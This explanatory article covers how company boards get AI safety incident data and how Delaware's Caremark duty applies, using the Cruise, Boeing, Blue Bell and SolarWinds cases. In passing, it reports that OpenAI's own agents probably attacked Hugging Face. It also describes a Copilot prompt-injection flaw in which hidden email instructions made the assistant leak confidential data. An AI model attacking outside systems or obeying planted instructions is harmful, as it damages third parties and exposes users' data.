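# Board oversight of AI safety and directors' access to incident data

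## What boards do and what counts as incident data

Board oversight of AI safety is the work a company's directors do to learn about and respond to the dangers of the AI systems the company builds or uses. Directors supervise the managers who run those systems day to day. US corporate law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the risks most central to their business. To do that, they need incident data, meaning the logs, reports and counts that record what has gone wrong. Engineers produce most of these records, and lawyers often help decide who reads them.

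### The Cruise accident

An accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 left an unusually full public record. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response for the boards of Cruise and two of its GM parent companies, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent traced the dragging to the software that detects collisions. The car's laser sensors had only the woman's raised leg in view, so the software located her at the side of the car and triggered the response meant for a side impact.

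News of the dragging spread unevenly inside Cruise. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night. A 45-second video of the whole event was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees received no alert until 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer working from other data told a 77-person chat channel that the car had driven on after the collision. Senior managers discussed the dragging at 6:00 and again at 6:45, but the chief legal officer went into briefings with officials without knowing about it. At 12:40 p.m., the engineering and safety teams asked senior leadership whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it. At 2:37 p.m., according to the timeline in Luu's notes on the investigation, Cruise sent the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, a written report that omitted the dragging.

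A director had to supervise Cruise's decisions that day about whether to keep the fleet running and what to tell regulators. She needed to hear by early afternoon that a car had dragged a person, that other cars ran the same software, and that Cruise's own engineers had raised the question of grounding them. She also needed to know whether anyone had described the dragging to regulators in words. Someone could have told her all of this by phone. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and Cruise then recalled 950 vehicle systems.

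The public record does not show clearly when GM's directors learned what had happened. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) found that the investigation quoted Cruise's staff at length but included nothing on GM's internal discussions. He also noted that Cruise first mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, "at the urging of GM". Someone at GM therefore knew enough to press for the disclosure, but the investigating lawyers did not say who.

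### The route from an engineer to the board

Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board hires and supervises the officers, the executives who run the company. Most directors of a large company have other work and meet as a board only several times a year, so they hand some subjects, such as audit or safety, to committees, smaller groups of directors who have more time for them. The general counsel (Cruise used the title chief legal officer) is the company's senior lawyer and represents the company, not the chief executive or any single director. The board secretary prepares the agenda, circulates the papers and keeps the minutes, the official record of what directors discussed and decided. At many companies one lawyer is both general counsel and board secretary.

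*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a division of labour for AI developers. A "risk owner" manages each risk, the board oversees senior management's decisions about it, and an independent audit function can challenge those decisions.

There may be half a dozen people between the engineer who notices a fault and the director who reads about it. The engineer, or whoever is on duty, gives the event a severity rating, which determines who is told. Cruise's response team first rated the October accident "Sev-1", a level for minor collisions, and about 20 people joined the online "war room". When the team raised it to "Sev-0" nearly two hours later, it paged up to 200 more. In a typical company, an investigator then writes up the cause, the head of safety condenses the write-up, lawyers edit it, the chief executive approves it, and the secretary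 adds a page to the board's papers. Each of them shortens the text, usually for a good reason, since no director can read a million lines of log. But the person who writes the last version may never have seen the log. Cruise gave a paralegal the main responsibility for its accident reports to NHTSA, and the ten-day report omitted the dragging because, in the words Luu quotes, "no one told the paralegal these facts needed to be added".

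Directors depend on this route for most of what they know. Delaware's corporation statute allows for this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on what officers and suitable experts tell them. The arrangement works badly when managers leave things out, and former OpenAI directors have complained that their managers did so. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes one of them as saying "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter".

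Other accounts concern GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing for release in 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes Altman, the chief executive, telling the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three changes to the model. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Windows Central, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the unreleased model was tested in India without the committee's approval, and that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a *New Yorker* investigation, according to which Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. These accounts are second-hand and come out of a bitter dispute, so they are weak evidence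 about anyone's motives, but they are better evidence that directors can find things out by chance and from outside the board's papers.

### Incidents, near misses and four layers of data

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, breaks its authorised limits or defeats a safeguard. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a later safeguard. Official definitions are often narrower. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "AI incident" only for events that lead to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, as *Name it to tame it* explains.

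A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant is an example of a near miss. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant hand over confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. If a thief had used it first, it would have caused an incident. Directors who hear only about harm don't learn of such flaws until after they have caused some.

Reporting laws can push companies towards the narrow view. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report "critical safety incidents", in most cases within 15 days of discovering them. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over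 a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature says that one amendment to the bill limited certain categories to events that "actually result in harm". A company that used those categories in its board reports would leave out a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

Incident data come in four layers, and a company can hold back any one of them while releasing the others.

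| Layer | What it contains | Example from the Cruise accident |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | What machines and witnesses recorded at the time | The 45-second video from nine cameras; more than 100 photographs and videos from the scene |
| Investigation report | A reconstruction of what happened and why | Exponent's technical analysis; Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise's dealings with officials |
| Summary | A few sentences or pages for a reader with little time | Quinn Emanuel's spoken briefings to the boards; Cruise's written reports to NHTSA |
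| Trend figure | A count or rate over time | One pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving |

The raw log of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, records everything that went in and came out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists its contents as the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and the times of each. The paper proposes including a redacted version in the incident report and having developers keep the complete log for investigators. But the log may be gone by the time an investigation starts. The paper notes that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the developer stored nothing. Public incident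 databases draw on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs.

A long investigation report can still omit what a board most wants to know. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but they left the safety of Cruise's vehicles and its safety processes to engineers. Exponent's engineers then excluded Cruise's overall safety systems and culture from their review. A director who had read both reports would still have lacked an outside opinion on whether Cruise ran its cars safely. The public received even less information. Smith found that Cruise had redacted Exponent's analysis so heavily that it blacked out even the number of cameras on the car.

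A company can hand over the raw log and still hide the main fact from anyone who reads only the summary, as most directors do. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on October 3, the same day it submitted a written report that omitted the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that, despite the video, Cruise had accepted responsibility for a criminal charge over the false record and would pay a $500,000 fine. The law may require little more than a summary. According to IRMI, the form for reporting a critical safety incident under New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

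Trend figures can reassure people who should be worried. Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the accident an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer judged the data too thin to justify a shutdown given the cars' good overall record of one injured pedestrian in five million miles. But the log indicated a fault that could recur whenever a car hit someone lying low in its path. NHTSA also counted incidents differently, opening an inquiry that covered the October accident and three other events involving pedestrians.

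### The legal terms

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice from disclosure in court. If an engineer writes to the general counsel to ask whether the company must report a crash, the company can normally refuse to produce the message. It cannot use the privilege to hide the crash itself, because the privilege does not cover the facts in the message.

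Work-product protection covers material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. For example, it covers a crash reconstruction that a lawyer orders after the victim threatens to sue, but not the car's routine driving log, because the company would have made the log anyway.

Waiver is the loss of either protection, usually because the company has shared the material too widely. A company can also waive protection deliberately. Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's report even though every page is marked "Privileged and Confidential". Cruise also gave prosecutors some privileged documents under what the U.S. Attorney's Office called a "limited waiver of privilege", and the office listed this among its reasons for settling the case.

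A derivative suit is a lawsuit that a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, often against its directors. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, shareholders brought a derivative suit against Boeing's directors, and the settlement money went to Boeing. A person injured by a product sues the company directly. The same accident can therefore lead to both kinds of case, with the same documents as evidence.

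Delaware law matters because American courts normally judge directors by the law of the state where their company is incorporated, wherever it does business. About two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated in Delaware. Some important AI companies are not, including Microsoft, which is incorporated in Washington State, and Tesla, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Much of the case law on board oversight comes from Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about directors without a jury.

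OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a benefit to the public. Their directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. Public benefit status does not give directors any more incident data.

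### The conflict between informing and protecting

Delaware judges ask whether directors tried in good faith to be informed, which is a much easier test for directors to pass than whether they prevented the accident. The best evidence that they tried is minutes and other written records showing that reports reached the board, that directors asked questions, and that they followed up at the next meeting.

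The people who document incidents have reasons to write little down. An injured person's lawyer may quote an engineer's frank sentence about a known fault, and each additional copy of a lawyer's memo adds to the risk of waiving legal privilege. A general counsel who asks the safety team to phone instead of writing may be giving sound advice for the injury suit, but this leaves directors with less to read before they decide and little to show a judge afterwards.

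## What the duty of oversight requires of directors

The duty of oversight requires directors to inform themselves about central risks by setting up a system of reports, and to respond to what the reports contain. Lawyers also call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company. Shareholders enforce it with two kinds of claim. In an information-system claim, they accuse directors of making no good-faith effort to get reports on a central risk. In a red-flag claim, they accuse directors of knowing about warning signs and consciously doing nothing. Judges dismiss most claims of both kinds and hardly ever decide one after a full trial, so nearly all the law comes from rulings on whether a case may go ahead.

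### Caremark and the duty to seek information

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), employees of a manufacturer had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". Directors could rely on this ruling for three decades. William Allen (1996), the head of the Court of Chancery, then read it narrowly in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. He reasoned that directors could assume their employees were honest but still needed some system for learning what went on in the company.

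Caremark supplied treatments such as infusions and growth hormone through about ninety branches. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors sent it patients whose care the government paid for. Federal law forbids paying for such referrals. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors to recover the money for the company.

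Lawyers had advised the directors that the contracts with doctors were lawful, though open to challenge. The board's ethics committee had reviewed an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls. Managers had told the board about training for the sales force, and the company had issued an ethics manual with a confidential hotline. But the directors probably did not know the details that later appeared in the indictments, such as payments to a doctor who did almost none of the consulting his contract required.

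The two sides agreed to settle without a trial, and Allen had to decide whether the terms were fair. He warned that his account of the facts did not deserve the same respect as findings made after a trial, because both sides wanted him to approve the deal. He approved it and called the claims against the directors "extremely weak". The directors paid nothing. Caremark agreed to set up a compliance committee of four directors, at least two of them from outside management. The committee would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board twice a year.

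Allen reasoned that directors have a legal role in supervising the company and cannot perform it without relevant and timely information. Federal sentencing rules from 1991 also offered lower penalties to companies with programmes for detecting lawbreaking, and he thought any rational director would take those rules into account. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring them the right information in time. They may decide how much detail it delivers. Even a sensible system will miss things, and directors are not liable for that.

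In the 1996 Caremark decision, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He acknowledged that this was a high bar but argued that it would make capable people more willing to serve on boards.

### Why carelessness is not enough

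Ten years later, Justice Holland, writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Employees of the bank AmSouth had failed to file the reports on suspicious transactions that the federal Bank Secrecy Act requires. The bank paid some $50 million in fines and penalties, according to *The AmSouth Litigation* (2006), a memo by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, which represented the directors. Shareholders sued fifteen current and former directors.

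AmSouth's directors had approved policies on suspicious transactions, assigned named employees and departments to file the reports, and received periodic updates from them. An outside auditor's report confirmed this. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case before trial. NAFCU's *Board of Director Lawsuit Based on BSA Violations* (2007), a note for credit unions, quotes the court's objection that the shareholders had tried to "equate bad outcome with bad faith".

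The court set out two routes to liability. The first, an information-system claim, applies when directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", in the test the law firm Morris James quotes. The second applies when they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it, and it covers most red-flag claims. On either route, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty, Compliance Week reported.

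Suppose a director skims a safety report and misses a sharp rise in accidents that any competent reader would have seen. He has been careless, perhaps grossly so, but he has not acted in bad faith. A director does act in bad faith if she sees the rise, understands that the board ought to respond, and does nothing. So does a director who knows that the board gets no reports on the company's main danger and doesn't try to get any. Directors rarely write down that they are ignoring their duty, so judges have to infer what they knew from the papers they received, the meetings they held and what they did next.

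The requirement of bad faith also explains why a common legal shield does not help directors here. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or acts in bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause, as Caremark did.

Allen had discussed oversight as part of the duty of care and noted that a charter clause might bar damages. In *Stone*, the Supreme Court treated a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty, even when directors gain nothing from it. The clause therefore does not apply if a shareholder proves bad faith, but a shareholder who proves only gross carelessness will usually recover nothing from the directors.

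### What a shareholder must plead

The company owns the right to sue its directors, and the directors normally decide whether it sues. A shareholder who wants to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, must either ask the board to sue first or explain, with specific facts, why asking would be futile. The shareholder can argue that too many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or are too close to the people the shareholder wants to sue.

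Before a shareholder of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, could sue two executives, he had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes. The Court of Chancery found that he had done so for only seven. The Supreme Court added one more director, a retired finance chief who had worked at the company for 28 years. The chief executive's family had hired and promoted him, and had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him. The court doubted that he could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive.

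The shareholder must then plead the oversight claim itself. For an information-system claim, he needs specific facts that would let a judge infer that directors made no good-faith effort to have a central risk reported to the board. For a red-flag claim, he must identify the warning and give reasons to believe that the directors received it, understood it and consciously failed to act. He must also connect the failure to a loss suffered by the company. He usually obtains these facts by inspecting board papers before he sues.

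At this stage, the judge assumes that the shareholder's specific factual allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in his favour. A shareholder who gets past this stage has not yet proved anything, but he can demand internal documents and question directors under oath. Directors then have a strong reason to settle, which is why so few cases in this area reach a final judgment.

### Two boards without a safety reporting system

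Blue Bell sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died in an outbreak that forced the company to recall all its products in 2015. Chief Justice Strine (2019) described in *Marchand v. Barnhill* how little the directors had heard beforehand. Inspectors had reported problems at the company's plants since 2009. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive results on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the January 29 board meeting did not mention them. The board's only recorded discussion of food safety before the recalls began was in September 2014, when a manager told the directors that a recent sanitation audit had gone well.

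The directors met again on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified the company of more positive samples. The minutes again contained no discussion of listeria. Blue Bell began a limited recall on February 23, and a manager mentioned it to the board on February 25. The board left the response to management. In late March, after health authorities had linked the company's products to infections in Kansas, the board passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and employees.

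The Court of Chancery had dismissed the shareholder's information-system claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and paid outsiders to test its plants, regulators inspected the plants, and managers regularly discussed operations with the board. The judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that these controls had worked badly.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Strine reasoned that the manuals and inspections informed managers, while the duty concerns information that reaches the board. General talk about operations was not enough, because managers at any company will mention some operational issue at every board meeting, so no board could ever fail that test. Because the company made almost nothing but ice cream, food safety was "essential and mission critical", and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves. The court sent the case back so that the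 shareholder could look for evidence, without finding the directors liable.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same approach to a much larger company in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, control software acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had internal processes for reviewing safety, but they did not extend to the board. Zurn compared the board's arrangements with those at Blue Bell.

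| What the court looked for | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible committee | No committee dealt with food safety | No committee had charge of aircraft safety; the audit committee dealt mainly with financial and compliance risk |
| A regular agenda item | No schedule for discussing food-safety risks | No regular discussion of aircraft safety |
| A protocol obliging managers to report | None; managers passed on some good news and withheld the bad test results | None; managers raised safety when they chose |
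| Minutes showing discussion | One favourable remark about an audit before the recalls | Much on production and business performance, little on safety |

Aviation regulators supervised Boeing closely and food regulators inspected Blue Bell, but neither board could rely on a regulator's work in place of its own. Zurn allowed the information-system claim against Boeing's directors to proceed, along with a red-flag claim based on their response to the first crash. The chief executive had assured them that the aircraft was safe, and they treated the crash largely as a publicity and legal problem. They did not seriously consider grounding the fleet until after the second crash. Zurn inferred bad faith partly from directors' public statements claiming credit for safety oversight they had not carried out. She dismissed the separate claims against Boeing's officers.

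The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three directors with safety experience on the board. It had to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair and publish an annual report on its safety work. It also had to set up an ombudsperson's office where employees who did certification work for the federal aviation regulator could raise concerns about pressure from managers without going through those managers.

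An AI company's board could set up all four arrangements in the table in a few weeks at little cost. It would assign safety to a committee, give safety regular time on the agenda, require managers to send reports on fixed dates, and record the discussion. If Blue Bell's board had required regular summaries of test results, managers would have had to send it the listeria findings or deliberately leave them out.

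### When the reports arrive and directors do nothing

Better reporting protects directors against an information-system claim, but it can also supply the evidence for a red-flag claim. This happened to the board of Clovis Oncology, a small drug company, a few months after the Blue Bell ruling (*Marchand*). Walsh and Mozal (2019), in *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, noted that the case against Clovis's directors was the first oversight claim after *Marchand* to get past the pleading stage.

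Clovis had no drugs on the market, and its prospects depended largely on a lung-cancer treatment called rociletinib. Vice Chancellor Slights's opinion in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019) described a board that paid close attention to the drug. One committee was responsible for regulatory compliance, several directors had long careers in medicine or biotechnology, and the board spent hours discussing the clinical trial. The directors followed one figure especially closely, the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Under the trial's rules, a patient counted only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage.

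At a meeting in June 2014, the board reviewed a presentation that gave a response rate of 58 per cent, and managers said the rate would improve as patients had their second and third scans. According to the shareholders, the directors could tell from this that the figure included unconfirmed responses. The directors later received a report that only 80 per cent of unconfirmed responses were eventually confirmed. The company kept publishing the higher rate and raised $287 million from investors that September. According to a later settlement with the federal securities regulator, a rate the company had presented as 60 per cent was only 40 per cent when limited to confirmed responses.

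Clovis eventually withdrew Roci from the drug regulator's consideration (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Delaware Court Again Finds Bad Faith Adequately Pled Against Directors*, 2019). The shareholders claimed that the company had lost $1 billion in value (Reynolds, *Directors May Face Oversight Liability*, 2019). The directors replied that the regulator did not clearly require confirmed responses in interim results. Slights could not settle that dispute before hearing evidence, so he assumed that the shareholders were right and let the red-flag claim proceed. He dismissed claims over share sales by directors and an executive because the sales were too small to suggest a bad motive.

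Clovis's directors were more exposed to liability because they were experts. A board without their expertise might have missed the difference between confirmed and unconfirmed scans, and a judge would have had less reason to infer that it knew the published figure was wrong. The same could happen at an AI company whose directors include machine-learning researchers. If managers report a low rate of dangerous outputs and mention that testers left out the hardest cases, those directors are more likely to understand that the true rate may be higher, and they will find it harder to explain why they did nothing.

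Directors can reduce this risk by asking questions, assigning someone to find the answers and recording what they decide. A judge will not assess whether the decision was the best one available. Refusing the reports does not remove the risk, because a board that deliberately avoids information about its company's central danger exposes itself to an information-system claim.

### Officers must report upward

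Directors see warnings only if executives pass them on. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had himself harassed employees. Fairhurst asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it did not describe a breach of duty, and Laster refused.

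Laster tied an officer's duty to the officer's job. A head of human resources must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the workforce, deal with warning signs and report serious ones to the chief executive or the board. A head of AI safety would have the same duty for dangerous faults in the company's models. An officer normally has no duty to monitor other departments, but may have to speak up about a sufficiently grave danger outside her own area. A breach still requires bad faith, so carelessly overlooking a report is not enough.

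In a second ruling that March, Laster dismissed the claim against McDonald's directors because they had known about the problem but had responded with outside consultants, new policies and training. The claim against Fairhurst then failed on procedural grounds, because directors who no longer faced liability could decide whether the company should sue him, and the shareholders had not asked them to. Officers still have a duty of oversight, but shareholders will often struggle to enforce it when the board has fulfilled its own duty. A board can enforce it more easily, by suing or firing an officer who hid an incident.

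### How little defeats a claim

In *Marchand*, Strine explained that earlier claims had usually failed because shareholders had to concede that the board had some kind of monitoring, such as a relevant committee, regular reports, or outside auditors and consultants. In the 2009 Citigroup case, the bank had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, but the shareholders did not dispute that it had procedures for monitoring risk. In a 2017 case about leaks from coal-ash ponds at the energy company Duke, managers had given directors presentations on the problems and what the company was doing to fix them. The 2015 General Motors case, which involved deaths, failed because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board and the shareholders were asking for a better one.

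Directors can also win when their managers lie to them. In *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), executives had deliberately hidden the backdating of share options from the audit committee, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors, who had a working committee. The software company SolarWinds won dismissal in 2022 even though its cybersecurity committee had failed to report to the full board on the subject. The judge considered the company to have an oversight system, though a poor one.

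Red-flag claims similarly fail when directors have made some effort to respond, even if that effort fell short. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, agreed with the federal consumer-finance regulator in 2017 to change how it sold credit scores. In 2022 the regulator sued, alleging that the company had broken the agreement. Shareholders accused the directors of knowingly letting this happen. Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the claim in October 2024 because the directors had received regular updates and had relied on managers who told them the company was working towards compliance.

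Courts are harder on directors who may have chosen to let the company break the law. In *Brewer v. Turner* (September 2025), the Court of Chancery allowed a case about overdraft fees at Regions, an American bank, to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the bank's leaders learned the fees were probably unlawful and kept collecting them. If the directors had stopped the fees promptly, their knowledge would have counted in their favour.

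A shareholder lawsuit against the directors of Meta, the owner of Facebook, got further than almost any other oversight case. The shareholders alleged that directors had let the company violate a 2012 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, which fined Meta $5 billion in 2019. The trial opened in July 2025, and the two sides settled on its second day for a reported $190 million. As a result, Mark Zuckerberg and several other directors did not testify, and the judge did not rule on what they had known.

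On these rulings, a board that receives a safety report every quarter, discusses it and asks a few questions will almost always defeat an information-system claim, even if the report is thin. If the board is told in every report that nothing serious has happened, it will probably also defeat a red-flag claim. A judge will not usually ask whether a competent board would have demanded better data.

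### Whether the duty changes behaviour

Critics think the doctrine is too easy to satisfy on paper. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that there was little evidence internal compliance structures reduce misconduct. She thought they might largely serve as window dressing that makes a company look respectable and lowers its legal liability. Her argument covers more than the Caremark duty, but it fits that duty closely, because judges can check whether a committee met four times a year much more easily than whether its members understood what they read. Other scholars have called for directors to do more, and Strine cited several of them in *Marchand* while conceding that the duty may not require "as much as some commentators wish".

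Defenders answer that the duty works mainly through the advice that companies receive, long before anyone sues. The Clovis ruling came out on October 1, 2019. Sullivan & Cromwell published a memo on it three days later, and Walsh and Mozal followed within two weeks with one that stressed board-level efforts to oversee compliance. Directors who have never read a Delaware opinion learn from such memos that they need a committee and a reporting schedule. In *A New Caremark Era* (2021), the legal scholar Roy Shapira argued that the recent rulings, together with shareholders' access to internal documents, had given the duty real force. Even if directors never pay damages, they do not want outsiders to read how they discussed a fatal accident.

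Boeing is a sobering example for the defenders. It created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019 and accepted the settlement's other reforms two years later. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The accident shows that a company can adopt almost everything the judges looked for and still build an unsafe aircraft, though one accident cannot show that the reforms failed, since nobody knows what would have happened without them.

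The critics are right about what the doctrine rewards, and the defenders are probably right that it makes boards discuss safety when they would otherwise ignore it. Blue Bell's directors had no reporting system, and even a mediocre one would have left them better informed. But a board that aims only to pass the legal test can let managers decide which incidents it hears about, and it will then learn little that managers want to withhold.

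## Deciding whether AI safety falls under the duty

Delaware courts have applied the duty of oversight to food safety at an ice-cream maker and aircraft safety at Boeing. Whether the duty covers AI safety at a particular company depends on how central AI safety is to the business, and on whether the company risks breaking the law or only losing money. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, noted in mid-May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI. Any answer therefore relies on comparison with older cases.

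### When a risk is mission-critical

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, found no clear standard in the Delaware cases for deciding which risks are mission-critical. Blue Bell and Clovis each depended on one product or type of product, and regulators could stop them from selling it.

In *Directors’ Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company’s Cybersecurity*, the law professor Jennifer Arlen (2025) concluded from the same cases that a legal risk is mission-critical if breaking the law could reduce the company's long-run value. This usually happens when enough customers leave to ruin the company, or when a regulator closes plants, withdraws a licence or bars the company from government work. On this test, the loss of future sales matters more than the size of a fine.

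Large companies with many products can't assume they have no such risks. According to the ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*, judges in cases about Walmart and McDonald's used a separate term, "central compliance risk". The McDonald's judge looked at the company's own policies, risk assessments and publicity about respectful workplaces. A company that advertises its AI as safe gives shareholders similar evidence.

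A company can also depend on AI without selling it. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by law professor Pierluigi Matera, gives the example of banks that use machine learning to detect money laundering. If the software fails, the bank may break the law every day without anyone noticing.

### The SolarWinds ruling

SolarWinds sold network management software that needed access to its customers' systems. Hackers, whom the shareholders described as Russian, hid malicious code in its software updates. The attack came to light in December 2020 and affected up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon. SolarWinds shares fell almost 40 per cent.

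Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. In February 2019, one of them heard a briefing that mentioned the company had used its incident-response process 94 times the year before. The committee planned to return to the subject in January 2020 but never scheduled the meeting. The full board did not discuss cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the discovery of the attack. For part of that time the company used the password "solarwinds123", but the shareholders did not allege that anyone had told the directors about it.

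In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock of the Delaware Court of Chancery agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical for an online service provider, but he dismissed the shareholders' suit against SolarWinds's directors. The shareholders had not identified any "positive law", meaning binding law, that the company had broken. They relied on guidance from the federal securities regulator and a New York Stock Exchange guide, but neither required specific security measures. SolarWinds also had at least a minimal reporting system, and its directors had not ignored warnings serious enough to suggest bad faith.

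Glasscock gave two reasons for caution about holding directors liable for ignoring business risk. Deciding how much to spend on preventing crime is ordinary work for a board, and a judge who reviews the decision after a disaster will be tempted to judge it by the outcome. It is also harder to connect directors with a loss that an outside criminal caused. He could imagine liability in an extreme case, but no Delaware court had decided such a case, and he left the question open.

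He relied partly on an earlier case about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott. In the opinion for that case, published by the Delaware Courts, the judge wrote that corporate governance "must evolve" as cybersecurity law develops, but she dismissed the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Firemen’s Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson* explains that the systems Marriott had acquired fell short of nonbinding industry standards. Marriott's board had received annual reports on cyber risks and hired outside consultants.

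In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the SolarWinds dismissal solely for the reasons Glasscock gave. The ruling does not exempt cybersecurity from the duty. Even if the shareholders had identified a violation of law, they would still have needed evidence of bad faith.

### How far the ruling carries over to AI

Some AI risks closely resemble the one at SolarWinds. If a thief steals a model's weights, or a criminal uses a model to write malware, an outsider has committed the crime. With other AI risks, the company's own system may do the damage. OpenAI, for example, found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. A developer in that position can't easily present itself as the victim, so Glasscock's doubt about the connection between directors and the loss has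 less force.

Arlen thinks the SolarWinds shareholders could have won with a different claim. SolarWinds had allegedly told customers that its security was better than it was, and lying to them was unlawful even though weak security mostly was not. In her view, when such lies could drive customers away, directors must have a system for checking the company's statements and assign the subject to a part of the board. They must also require managers to report false statements, and see that the company investigates them and stops making them. She suggests the same reasoning should apply to companies that lie about product safety.

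Her argument fits AI developers because they publish long accounts of how they test and restrain their models. But no court has adopted it, and the allegations against SolarWinds were never proved at trial. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company over some of the statements and dropped the case in November 2025.

### New statutes for the largest developers

Since the SolarWinds ruling, legislators have written binding safety rules for the largest AI developers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its governance duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments, security for model weights,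 incident response and internal governance. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

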